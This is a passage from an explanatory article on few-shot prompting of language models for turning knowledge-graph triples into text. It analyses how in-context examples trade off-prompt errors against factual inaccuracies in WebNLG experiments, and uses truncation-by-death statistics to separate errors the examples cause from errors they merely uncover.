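# Few-shot prompting of language models and the trade-off between off-prompt and factual errors

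## What few-shot prompting is and how its errors are classed

In few-shot prompting, the user gives a language model an instruction, a small number of example inputs with their outputs, and then a new input to answer. The input-output pairs are called in-context examples, demonstrations or shots. Prompting without them is called zero-shot prompting.

Examples in a prompt often help a model attempt the task in the requested form, but their effect on the accuracy of the content is less settled. Schneider, Klettner and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Conversational Large Language Models in Knowledge-Based Text Generation*, had four models turn database facts into sentences. They found that with examples, the models no longer failed to attempt the task, but two of them produced a larger share of sentences with wrong or missing facts. Whether that rise is a real drawback of using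 examples depends a good deal on how one defines and counts the errors.

### Prompts and next-token prediction

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it reaches a stopping point. The prompt is the text that the model starts from. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout, so users can specify what they want only through the prompt.

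Here is a zero-shot prompt, loosely based on the task that Schneider and colleagues used:

```
Write a short text that states the facts.

Facts: Super Capers, writer, Ray Griggs;
       Super Capers, running time, 98 minutes
Text:
```

And here is the same request as a few-shot prompt:

```
Write a short text that states the facts.

Facts: Tennessee Titans, coach, Mike Mularkey
Text: Mike Mularkey is the coach of the Tennessee Titans.

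Facts: Alfred N. Phillips, successor, Albert E. Austin
Text: Albert E. Austin succeeded Alfred N. Phillips.

Facts: Super Capers, writer, Ray Griggs;
       Super Capers, running time, 98 minutes
Text:
```

In both cases the model continues the text after the last label. In the second prompt, a plain sentence has already followed that label twice, so another is likely to come next. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes few-shot examples as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. The number of examples that counts as "few" varies a lot. Schneider and colleagues used three, while the work that made the technique famous typically used 10 to 100.

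*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues credit the idea of specifying a task through the prompt to research on the earlier model GPT-2. They used a larger model and systematically compared prompts with no examples, one example and several. The usual alternative at the time was to train a model further on thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

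One of their tests shows why a model like GPT-3 needed examples. LAMBADA is a set of passages in which the model has to supply the last word. The passages don't specify that the answer must be exactly one word, so a model that only predicts text also gives probability to longer continuations that are good English. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and put answered ones in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several. It scored only 72.5% with one example, and they suggest this may be because models need several examples to recognise the pattern. The few-shot format lowered the accuracy of their smallest model by almost 20%. The zero-shot prompts did not use the fill-in-the-blank format, so the examples may not account for all of GPT-3's gain.

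LAMBADA also shows how a single accuracy score can mix two problems. A model scores zero on a passage whether it continues sensibly with the wrong kind of text or picks the wrong word. Question-answering scores may mix the same problems. On the WebQuestions dataset, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 14.4% without examples to 41.5% with them, while on TriviaQA it rose only from 64.3% to 71.2%. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data. If style was the problem, part of the rise came from answers taking the expected form, with no change in the model's factual knowledge.

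### What further training changes

The original GPT-3 was a base model, trained only to predict the next token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The base model continues the prompt as if it were part of a web page, and a page containing that request could plausibly go on to list similar topics.

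An instruction-tuned model has had further training on instructions or conversations so that it does what the user asks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a base model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 existing datasets rephrased as instructions. They then tested it on kinds of task left out of that training. Without any examples in the prompt, it beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

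Instead of using existing datasets, Ouyang and colleagues hired labelers to write answers for GPT-3 to imitate and to rank its outputs. They trained GPT-3 on both and called the result InstructGPT. To make the comparison with the original GPT-3 fair, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the few-shot text that would best put it into what they called an instruction-following mode, and they put the best text in front of every request. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot text 71% of the time. The examples therefore closed some, but less than half, of the gap between the base model and the instruction-tuned one.

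Instruction tuning makes a model more likely to attempt the task and less likely to make up information. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) emphasises the first effect, describing the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. On tasks where the output should contain nothing beyond the input, such as summarising, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. Tuning therefore differs from remedies that reduce one kind of failure but increase the other.

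Wei and colleagues found that, even after instruction tuning, adding examples improved their model on every group of tasks they tried. The gains were largest on tasks with long or complex outputs, such as translation and writing text from structured data. They tentatively suggest that the examples clarified the output format.

Task fine-tuning is narrower because the extra training covers a single task, such as translation. The examples go into the training data instead of a few-shot prompt, and there are usually far more of them. Brown and colleagues say thousands to hundreds of thousands is typical. A model can have had both kinds of training, and "fine-tuned" alone could refer to either.

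Much task fine-tuning now uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone. A model's weights sit in large matrices. Take one such matrix *W*, with *k* rows and *d* columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all *k* × *d* numbers in it. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* with *k* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *d* columns, where *r* is small. The adapted model then uses

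*W* + *BA*

in place of *W*. If *k* and *d* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. For GPT-3 the saving can reach a factor of 10,000, according to *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, restates the usual recipe: *B* starts at zero, so that the model begins training with its behaviour unchanged, and at the end *BA* goes into *W* for good, so the adapted model costs no more to run than the original. LoRA is a way of training and says nothing about the purpose. One can use it for instruction tuning as well as for a single task.

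### Off-prompt and inaccurate outputs

An off-prompt output does not do the requested task, or contradicts the requested format. An on-prompt output attempts the task in the requested form. It is inaccurate if its content is wrong or incomplete.

An output can be inaccurate in at least three ways. The model can invent something the source does not support, alter something the source contains, or omit something the output should have included. For example, the source fact in the prompts above is that Ray Griggs wrote the 98-minute film *Super Capers*. A correct output would be "Ray Griggs wrote Super Capers, which runs for 98 minutes." The four outputs below illustrate what can go wrong.

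| Output | Class | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Griggs wrote and directed Super Capers, which runs for 98 minutes. | Inaccurate (invention) | The source has no information about a director |
| Ray Griggs wrote Super Capers, which runs for 89 minutes. | Inaccurate (alteration) | 98 has become 89 |
| Ray Griggs wrote Super Capers. | Inaccurate (omission) | The running time is missing |
| The facts are: Super Capers, writer, Ray Griggs; Super Capers, running time, 98 minutes. | Off-prompt | The output repeats the input instead of turning it into a sentence |

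The first output would count as an invention even if Griggs did direct the film, because the test is whether the source supports the claim. "Hallucination", in the sense of content that the source does not support, covers the invented director and the altered running time, but not the missing one.

A single output can contain more than one kind of error. Schneider and colleagues describe a model that should have written that binignit is a dessert from the Philippines, but wrote "Philippines is a dessert." The output omits the dessert's name and puts the country in its place, so it is both an omission and an alteration. Their scheme has one label, "inaccurate", for anything incomplete or factually incorrect. They mention invented information, twisted numbers and omitted facts, but don't publish separate rates for them. Separate rates would be useful because someone who wants short summaries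 may tolerate an omission but never a changed dose or date.

### Where the off-prompt label comes from

The label "off-prompt" appeared earlier in Scarecrow, a scheme for marking errors in machine-written text, from *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021). Models wrote a paragraph continuing a one-sentence prompt in the style of a news story. Crowd workers then marked each stretch of text where they saw a problem and assigned it one of ten error types. They marked more than 41,000 stretches in about 1,300 paragraphs, some of which were written by humans.

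In Scarecrow, off-prompt text is text that is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it. In one example, the prompt is about dogs as the new kids, and the continuation turns to how often people visit the dentist. In another, the prompt announces record economic growth in China, and the continuation describes the Chinese economy shrinking by 10%. Neither example involves format, and a news continuation has no set format to break beyond being a continuation.

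Dou and colleagues did find something closer to a format failure. Given a question about whether the reader prefers the outdoors to ringing phones, GPT-3 sometimes produced more questions, as if continuing a questionnaire, while other continuations developed the opening into an article. They judged this out of place but not literally off-prompt. Workers also marked off-prompt more often than any other error in the human-written paragraphs. Dou and colleagues suspected a high rate of false alarms, so the label was somewhat unreliable even in its original setting.

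Schneider and colleagues define off-prompt as output that is both unrelated to the prompt and contradicts the desired format. Their example is a model that repeats its input. A copy of the input is hardly unrelated to the prompt, so in practice the label depends on whether the output contradicts the desired format. They cite Dou and colleagues for the general weaknesses of language models but don't name Scarecrow as the source of their labels. They still seem likely to have borrowed from it, since "redundant" also appears in both schemes.

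The change in definition matters most for contradictions. Suppose the source gives a running time of 98 minutes and the output gives 89. This error is off-prompt under Scarecrow's definition because the output contradicts its prompt, but inaccurate under the later one because the output is a proper sentence with a wrong number. Off-prompt rates from the two schemes are therefore not comparable. The later definition, which limits off-prompt errors to failures of task or format, is the useful one for studying the effect of examples in the prompt.

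### Counting the two errors

The output that copied its input has every fact and the right number, but it isn't the sentence the user asked for, so it contains no attempt at the task whose accuracy could be checked. For this reason, Schneider and colleagues counted off-prompt outputs among all the outputs they examined, but where a model had produced off-prompt outputs, they counted inaccuracies only among the on-prompt ones. The two rates are shares of different sets, so adding them gives a meaningless number. When examples bring more outputs on-prompt, the set in which inaccuracies can occur also grows.

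Ouyang and colleagues instead had labelers answer separate yes-or-no questions about each output, one on whether it failed to follow the correct instruction or task and another on hallucination, so a single output could receive both marks. This design seems just as reasonable, but its error rates aren't directly comparable with those of a study that checks accuracy only in outputs that follow the instruction or task.

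Hand-labelling is slow, and many studies of translation and text generation use an automatic score called BLEU instead. BLEU measures how many of the words and short word sequences in an output also appear in a human-written reference text, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. It doesn't weight words by their importance to the meaning, so a single wrong number in an otherwise matching sentence barely lowers the score.

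Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, found that changing "the best" pizza to "the worst" in a restaurant review left a BLEU score of 0.73 out of 1, while a harmless change of one word elsewhere in the sentence left 0.76. BLEU is nearly blind to such errors, but not completely. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) reports that BLEU is more sensitive to changed numbers and names than to changed ordinary nouns. A wrong number therefore does lower the score, but by far too little to reflect how much it would matter to a reader who relied on it. Failures of form lower the score much more. In the tests by Schneider and colleagues, copying the input facts scored 0.02.

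## Turning graph facts into sentences

Schneider and colleagues ran their experiment on WebNLG, a standard benchmark for turning database facts into text. The facts come from DBpedia, a public database built from Wikipedia, which stores each fact as a triple of subject, property and object, such as (*Super Capers*, writer, Ray Griggs). Triples that share subjects or objects form a small knowledge graph. Each WebNLG item pairs a set of one to seven triples with texts people wrote to express the same facts. The 2020 version has 1,779 English test items.

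A model that can do this could be used in a chatbot that answers from a database instead of from memory. *Augmenting Knowledge-Based Conversational Search Systems With Large Language Models* (Klettner, 2023), a master's thesis by one of the co-authors, describes the same experiment in more detail and sets out the group's intended design. One step turns the user's question into a database query, and a later step puts the result into a sentence.

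To turn graph facts into a sentence, the model has to group related facts, put property names such as "birthPlace" into English, merge facts about the same subject and get the grammar right. All the facts are in the prompt, so the model doesn't need outside knowledge and the content is fairly easy to check.

### The four models and two prompts

Three of the four models start from the same weights. LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, is a base model with 7 billion weights. Vicuna-7B is LLaMA-7B after further training on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The researchers made the third model, LLaMA-FT-7B, by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the WebNLG task with LoRA. The common starting point makes it easier to attribute differences between the three to their training. The fourth model is the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model. OpenAI hasn't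 confirmed its size, but Klettner puts it at about 150 billion weights.

To make the fine-tuning data, the researchers arranged the 13,211 WebNLG training items into 26,422 conversations. Each conversation contained one to four unrelated requests with their answers, and each item appeared in about five conversations. The longer conversations imitated few-shot prompts, so LLaMA-FT's training data included both zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

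The zero-shot prompt opened with the instruction "Generate a concise text for the given set of triples." A second sentence limited the model to information from the triples, which came next. The few-shot prompt kept this instruction and added three in-context examples, formatted as if they were earlier user requests and model answers. In each example, the label "Input triples:" came before the data and "Output text:" before the answer. Klettner explains that such keywords, which were considered good practice, mark where new content begins.

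The examples grew in size. The first had one triple, about the coach of the Tennessee Titans. The second had three triples about the politician Alfred N. Phillips, and its answer gave his successor, birthplace and office in one sentence. The third had five triples about a university building, Alan B. Miller Hall, and its answer covered the owner, completion date, address, town and architect in three sentences. The answers also demonstrated things the instruction didn't cover, such as replacing the underscores in names like "Mike_Mularkey" with spaces, writing the date 2009-06-01 as 1 June 2009, and combining related facts without leaving any out.

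The other settings were the same for both prompts. The software always picked the most probable next token and cut off outputs after 128 tokens.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. An early version asked for a "textual description" instead of a "text". Given two triples about the clubs of the footballer Aleksandre Guruli, a model described the data, writing that the triples contained two objects, both with the property "club", instead of saying that Guruli had played for both clubs. Klettner saw this in several outputs and changed the wording. Some off-prompt errors may therefore come from an ambiguous instruction, and rewriting the instruction can sometimes remove them without adding examples.

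### Errors with and without examples

After reading through the outputs, Schneider and colleagues grouped the common errors into five types. Besides off-prompt and inaccurate outputs, they counted outputs that left database names in their raw form ("unlexicalized"), repeated information needlessly ("redundant") or used a language other than English ("mistranslated"). These are their examples:

| Type | What the output should have conveyed | What the model wrote |
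|---|---|---|
| Off-prompt | GMA Network is a public company | "The input triples are:", followed by the unchanged data |
| Inaccurate | Binignit is a dessert from the Philippines | "Philippines is a dessert." |
| Unlexicalized | *The Two Towers* followed *The Fellowship of the Ring* | "The_Fellowship_of_the_Ring was followed by The_Two_Towers." |
| Redundant | The Pontiac Rageous was a coupe, assembled in Detroit and produced only in 1997 | Several sentences that kept returning to "It was a coupe" and "It was assembled in 1997" |
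| Mistranslated | The location, altitude and time zone of Ciudad Ayala in Mexico | A description of the city in Spanish |

Two of the researchers then labelled a sample of outputs from each model. The next table shows the percentage of outputs with each type of error, first without examples and then with them. An asterisk marks percentages calculated from on-prompt outputs only.

| Type | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-FT-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
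|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-prompt | 65 → 0 | 27 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Inaccurate | 60* → 61 | 41* → 48 | 19 → 17 | 13 → 11 |
| Unlexicalized | 69* → 0 | 27* → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| Redundant | 23* → 7 | 2* → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Mistranslated | 0 → 0 | 1* → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

With examples, none of the labelled outputs was off-prompt, and the raw database names disappeared. LLaMA, the base model, improved most. Without examples, it had ignored the task or the format in nearly two-thirds of the outputs, and most of the sentences it did write contained raw names. It had also sometimes repeated the same words until it reached the token limit, which became less common with examples. In rare cases, Vicuna switched to another language, for instance when most of the triples contained Spanish words. Schneider and colleagues suspect that translation requests in its training conversations caused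 this.

The share of inaccurate outputs didn't fall in the same way. It rose by seven percentage points for Vicuna and one for LLaMA, and fell by two for each of the other models. Two points is only about three outputs, so only Vicuna's change is large enough to deserve much attention. The share rose only in the two models that had gone off-prompt without examples. Their zero-shot shares leave out the off-prompt outputs, so the increase could come from inputs the models had previously failed to attempt rather than from worse answers to the rest.

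The group has described these figures in two ways. Schneider and colleagues wrote that examples "led to a relative increase of inaccurate generations". Klettner, reporting identical rates in a thesis a few months earlier, wrote that prompts with and without examples behaved similarly in this respect. Klettner's description is more accurate for three of the four models. The stronger wording in the paper is based almost entirely on Vicuna's results.

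Some of the inaccurate outputs described in the thesis had a decimal point in the wrong place or entirely different digits. Others confused the relation between two things, for example by reversing which of two works came first. Without separate rates for each kind of error, one can't tell whether Vicuna's extra errors were mostly omissions or more serious errors.

A user in 2023 who mainly cared about accuracy would have done better to change the model than to adjust the examples in the prompt. Examples changed the rate of inaccurate outputs by at most seven points. Without examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 47 points lower than LLaMA's, and fine-tuning LLaMA on the task lowered its rate by about 40 points.

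### A format error that the examples added

The examples removed one kind of format error but introduced another. Models copied the label "Output text:" from the example answers into their own. Schneider and colleagues dealt with this by post-processing. A simple rule deleted the label, along with any instructions or examples that a model had repeated from the prompt. They then calculated BLEU, the measure of word overlap with human-written texts, both before and after this cleaning:

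| Model | No examples, raw | No examples, cleaned | Three examples, raw | Three examples, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA-FT-7B | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

In the raw scores, adding examples appeared to make GPT-3.5-Turbo's output slightly worse, with BLEU falling from 0.41 to 0.39. After cleaning, the score with examples was 0.44, better than without them. Translation edit rate shows the same reversal more clearly. It counts the edits needed to turn an output into a human-written text, relative to the length of that text, so lower is better. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate rose from 0.56 without examples to 0.65 with them, then fell to 0.50 after cleaning.

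Cleaning made no difference to Vicuna or GPT-3.5-Turbo when the prompt contained no examples, which suggests that the examples caused the unwanted text. LLaMA needed cleaning with both prompts, but the effect was far larger with examples. Its raw few-shot score of 0.11 was lower than its cleaned zero-shot score of 0.15, so most of the benefit of the examples appeared only after cleaning.

LLaMA-FT's score improved by 0.05 after cleaning even when the prompt had no examples. The model had probably learned to write the label from its fine-tuning conversations, which imitated few-shot prompts. If so, fine-tuning had made it write the label with or without examples, while the other models did so only when examples were present.

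This fault is annoying but easy to fix. Someone who shows raw outputs to users would have to delete the label or leave it out of the example answers. No similar rule can delete a wrong number, because software can't detect one without comparing the sentence with the triples.

The leaked label also complicates the finding that examples eliminated off-prompt errors. An answer that begins with a stray label strictly violates the requested format, but the annotators recorded no off-prompt outputs under the few-shot prompt. Either they read cleaned outputs or they didn't count the label as an error. They labelled cleaned outputs in the group's companion experiment on database queries, so they may well have done so here too. The zero in the table is best read as the number of off-prompt errors left after cleaning.

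BLEU is also a poor guide to which model is the most accurate. LLaMA-FT had the highest score, 0.53 against 0.44 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but slightly more inaccurate outputs, at 17% against 11%. This is partly because BLEU scores depend on style. The human-written WebNLG texts pack many facts into each sentence. One gives the length, star, writer and title of *Super Capers* in a single sentence, while GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote three short ones for the same facts. The prompts also listed the object of each triple first, which led some models to begin with the object and use the passive voice, whereas the human writers mostly began with the subject. LLaMA-FT had seen thousands of the human texts and could imitate them. The three few-shot examples were in the same compact style, so some of the few-shot gain in BLEU may also reflect style.

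### How the researchers chose the outputs they labelled

The error percentages come from labelling only the lowest-scoring outputs, so they don't describe typical ones. Schneider and colleagues chose these outputs by averaging BLEU and METEOR, another measure of overlap with human texts, across all the models. Klettner explains that the aim was to get an upper bound on the error rates. The 61% inaccuracy rate for LLaMA with examples therefore applies to this low-scoring sample, not to everything it wrote.

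The rates may not be upper bounds. Low-scoring outputs probably contain more errors on average, but Klettner noticed while labelling that some were correct and merely worded differently from the human texts. A sentence with a single wrong digit can also score well and be left out of the sample. The selection probably also favoured large sets of triples, since scores fell as the number of triples rose, and the topics with the worst scores, such as food and sports teams, had some of the largest sets.

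The sample size is unclear from the paper alone. The text describes 75 outputs without examples and 75 with them, while the heading of the error table refers to 150 outputs. The thesis resolves this by describing 150 outputs of each kind for every model.

The published percentages for LLaMA's zero-shot outputs also fit a total of 150 but not 75. With 75 outputs, an off-prompt rate of 65% would leave 26 on-prompt. The inaccuracy rate could not then be 60%, because 15 out of 26 is 58% and 16 out of 26 is 62%. With 150 outputs, 52 or 53 would be on-prompt, and 31 out of 52 rounds to 60%.

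The comparison has two further limitations. Neither account specifies whether the 150 inputs were the same under both prompts. If the researchers ranked the two sets of outputs separately, the inputs may have differed, which could account for some of the difference in errors. The annotators also belonged to the project, and only one person labelled each output, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed. Deciding whether a slightly vague sentence counts as "incomplete" takes judgement, and a few such decisions could shift a rate by several points.

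The experiment used one instruction and one fixed set of three examples, and the researchers ran each model once. A different set of examples might have affected Vicuna differently. The study therefore gives strong evidence that off-prompt errors disappeared, because those changes were very large, but much weaker evidence that factual errors increased.

### Newer models on the same task

In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma 4, IBM's Granite 4.2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra on two versions of WebNLG and the related benchmark DART. They compared these prompted models with T5-large, an older and much smaller model that they fine-tuned on each dataset. They turned off the step-by-step reasoning that many current models can do before answering, or set it to the minimum.

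GPT-5 mini still went off-prompt when told only to generate text from the graph. The input marked the subject, relation and object of each triple with short tags, and the model sometimes wrote about these tags as if they were real things, such as "Entity H" and "Entity R". Other outputs included comments. One stated that the footballer Abel Hernandez "is a club for the Uruguay national football team", then added a note with a better phrasing in case the user had meant something else. Priyanka and colleagues then wrote a longer instruction that explained the tags and prohibited commentary, and they report that it eliminated these errors.

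Detailed instructions seem to work for other current models as well. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models, with about 2 billion to 122 billion weights, a long list of requirements and no examples. Two other language models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, checked every output against its triples. Each classified only 0.1% of the English outputs as being in the wrong language or copying the triples. The rate was 36% to 38% in Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, largely because the small models often failed to write it. If the instruction is detailed enough, examples can now remove very few off-prompt errors, at least in English.

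Examples can still bring the wording closer to human texts. Priyanka and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini and a small version of Gemma 4 between zero and five examples, choosing the training items most similar to each input. Scores rose with up to three examples and fell with more. They published these results only as curves, without exact figures. The scores compare outputs with human-written texts, so they don't show whether the extra examples affected the number of false statements.

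For the prompted models, the researchers checked faithfulness to the graph only in outputs written with three examples. Without a comparison to outputs written with no examples, the study can't confirm or refute the rise that Schneider and colleagues saw in Vicuna. It does separate the kinds of error that the earlier study combined under "inaccurate".

To do this, one of the researchers read the outputs of T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra for the same 110 graphs, and a second reviewed every disputed decision. The numbers of outputs with each kind of error were as follows:

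| Error | T5-large, fine-tuned | Nemotron-3-Ultra, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Altered name or value, or wrong or reversed relation | 10 | 0 |
| Plausible addition that the graph doesn't support | 3 | 9 |
| Missing triple | 11 | 1 |

T5-large mostly corrupted or omitted facts, while Nemotron mostly added to them. Excluding omissions, Priyanka and colleagues counted 14 unfaithful outputs from T5-large, though their breakdown accounts for only 13, and 9 from Nemotron. With so few outputs, that difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in the type of error is much clearer, and it matters to users because an altered value can mislead a reader directly, while an unsupported addition may be harmless or even true.

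The researchers also had two language models judge all 1,862 test outputs from the older WebNLG version. The stricter judge found unfaithful content in 17.5% of T5-large's outputs and in 4.5% to 9.7% of those from the four prompted models. The more lenient judge put the rates at 12.1% for T5-large and 2.4% to 5.3% for the prompted models. Yet T5-large had the highest BLEU score on this dataset. In the 2024 study, the fine-tuned LLaMA also beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on BLEU but made slightly more errors.

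These automatic rates probably understate the prompted models' errors. On the 110 graphs that people had checked, the judges caught most of the altered facts but only one of the twelve unsupported additions, which were Nemotron's only faithfulness errors. On the full dataset, the judges did catch one kind of addition, in which a model reworded a relation to mean more than it should, such as turning "language" into "official language" or "largest city" into "county seat".

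Errors increased with the size of the graph, particularly for the fine-tuned models. According to the stricter judge, T5-large left out at least one triple in 0.9% of outputs when the graph had a single triple and in 34.3% when it had five. For Nemotron the rates were 0% and 6.8%. The error rate on long inputs can therefore be much higher than the average over a whole test set.

Kochelka and colleagues report rates by type for a wider range of models, but only for prompts without examples. The figures below are percentages of outputs in all four languages they tested, for inputs that the models themselves had classed as true. The large models are Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, and the small ones have roughly 2 to 3 billion weights. Each cell gives Kimi's figure first and DeepSeek's second.

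| Error | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language or copied triples | 0.7 / 1.6 | 20.6 / 22.3 |
| Unsupported information | 0.6 / 3.2 | 3.6 / 13.0 |
| Missing facts | 0.3 / 0.1 | 9.7 / 3.2 |
| Reversed relation | 0.4 / 0.6 | 2.9 / 2.9 |
| Wrong relation between correct entities | 0.7 / 0.6 | 5.2 / 4.7 |

Large models made few errors of any type, while small ones still made many. But the two judges' counts of the small models' errors differed sharply by type. Kimi counted nearly three times as many omitted facts as invented ones, while DeepSeek counted four times as many invented facts as omitted ones. Kimi's overall faithfulness scores agreed much better with human ratings, so its counts are probably more reliable. Kochelka and colleagues caution, though, that both judges' labels for particular error types are less stable than their overall scores.

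## Whether examples cause inaccuracies or uncover them

Examples can raise the number of inaccurate outputs without making a model less accurate. A model that copies its input when given no examples may attempt the task when given some, and each wrong sentence it then writes adds an inaccuracy. The examples only uncovered that error if the model would have made the same mistake attempting the task without them, but they caused it if the model would otherwise have got the sentence right.

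The published WebNLG figures can partly separate these explanations. Neither Schneider and colleagues nor Klettner made the calculations below. The last digit is sometimes uncertain because the calculations use rounded percentages from the published error table.

### Two error rates

The conditional error rate is the share of inaccurate outputs among on-prompt outputs only. The overall error rate is their share among all outputs. The two are related as follows:

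overall error rate = share of outputs on-prompt × conditional error rate

Without examples, 35% of LLaMA's labelled outputs were on-prompt and 60% of those were inaccurate, so 21% of all its labelled outputs were on-prompt but inaccurate (0.35 × 0.60). With examples, every output was on-prompt and 61% were inaccurate. The share of Vicuna's outputs that were on-prompt but inaccurate rose from 30% (0.73 × 0.41) to 48%. The table divides all the labelled outputs from both models into three groups.

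| Model and prompt | Off-prompt | Inaccurate | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no examples | 65% | 21% | 14% |
| LLaMA-7B, three examples | 0% | 61% | 39% |
| Vicuna-7B, no examples | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Vicuna-7B, three examples | 0% | 48% | 52% |

Accurate outputs became more common along with inaccurate ones, because the outputs that had been off-prompt now fell into one group or the other.

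Most of the rise in the overall rate comes from the larger number of attempts. If LLaMA's conditional rate had stayed at 60%, bringing the other 65% of outputs on-prompt would still have produced 39 of the 40 points by which its overall rate rose. The same calculation for Vicuna gives 11 of 18 points. The remaining 1 point for LLaMA and 7 for Vicuna come from the change in the conditional rate.

"Accurate" here ignores other types of error, and counting them makes the examples look better. A sentence full of raw database names counts as accurate if its facts are right. When the prompt contained no examples, 69% of LLaMA's on-prompt outputs had such names, so at most 11% of its zero-shot outputs were both accurate and free of them. With examples, at least 32% were accurate and had neither raw names nor needless repetition.

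The choice of denominator matters in other evaluations too. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tests models on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. Kimi-K3 ranks first and Qwen3.8-Max third if invalid responses count as wrong, but Qwen3.8-Max ranks first if they are excluded. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and answers, does not report accuracy gains where software could extract an answer from fewer than 95% of the baseline outputs, since part of the gain might come from easier extraction. Of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition, 45 fell below that threshold.

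### Easier and harder inputs

The conditional rate leaves out outputs that contain nothing to check, so the rates with and without examples cover different inputs. Vicuna's rate without examples comes from the 73% of inputs that it answered on-prompt, while its rate with examples comes from all of them. If Vicuna tended to go off-prompt on harder inputs, adding examples would bring those inputs into the conditional rate and raise it, even if the examples had no effect on the accuracy of any sentence.

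Medical statisticians know this problem as truncation by death. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* describes a trial that measures patients' quality of life a year after they enrol. The measure is undefined for anyone who has died by then. If the treatment keeps some very ill patients alive, the average quality of life among survivors could be lower in the treated group, even though the treatment harmed nobody. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that such a comparison involves two different populations and need not measure a causal effect in either. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) points out that the problem also arises in education, where only students who stay enrolled have a final test score.

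A common response is principal stratification, which sorts people by what would happen to them under each treatment. Researchers can compare quality of life with and without the treatment only among people who would survive either way. According to *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016), the statistician James Robins proposed in 1986 to estimate the effect in this group, before the term "principal stratum" was introduced.

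In the WebNLG experiment, the equivalent group is the inputs that a model answers on-prompt with or without examples. The remaining inputs produce recovered outputs, which are on-prompt only when the prompt has examples. To learn whether examples cause inaccuracies, one needs to know how adding them changes the error rate in the first group.

Another option is a combined outcome, such as the share of all outputs that are both on-prompt and accurate. By that measure, the examples helped both models. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) describes the drawback in the medical case, where a combined outcome measures a real causal effect but mixes the effect on survival with the effect on quality of life. Here it mixes a large improvement in format with a possible loss of accuracy.

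### What the WebNLG figures allow

Suppose that the labelled inputs were the same under both prompts, which neither account confirms. Let *s* be the share of inputs that a model answered on-prompt without examples. With examples, let *a* be the error rate on those same inputs and *r* the error rate of the recovered outputs. Then

error rate with examples = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

The published figures give the left-hand side and *s*, but not *a* or *r*. If the examples did no net harm, *a* equals the conditional rate without examples, and one can solve for *r*. For LLaMA,

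*r* = (0.61 − 0.35 × 0.60) / 0.65 = 0.62

and for Vicuna,

*r* = (0.48 − 0.73 × 0.41) / 0.27 = 0.67

The examples could have caused none of the rise in inaccuracies if about 62% of LLaMA's recovered outputs and 67% of Vicuna's were inaccurate. This is easy to believe for LLaMA, because 60% of its other outputs were inaccurate. For Vicuna, the rate among recovered outputs would have to be much higher than the 41% among its other outputs.

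That is plausible but far from certain. Scores fell as the number of triples grew, so the inputs varied in difficulty. However, neither account reports off-prompt outputs by number of triples, and the one off-prompt example that Schneider and colleagues printed has a single triple, which should be the easiest kind of input. Vicuna may have gone off-prompt for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

The next table shows how much the conclusion about Vicuna depends on the unknown rate. Its last column compares the implied rate with Vicuna's 41% on the same inputs without examples.

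| Assumed error rate of recovered outputs | Implied error rate of the other outputs with examples | Change |
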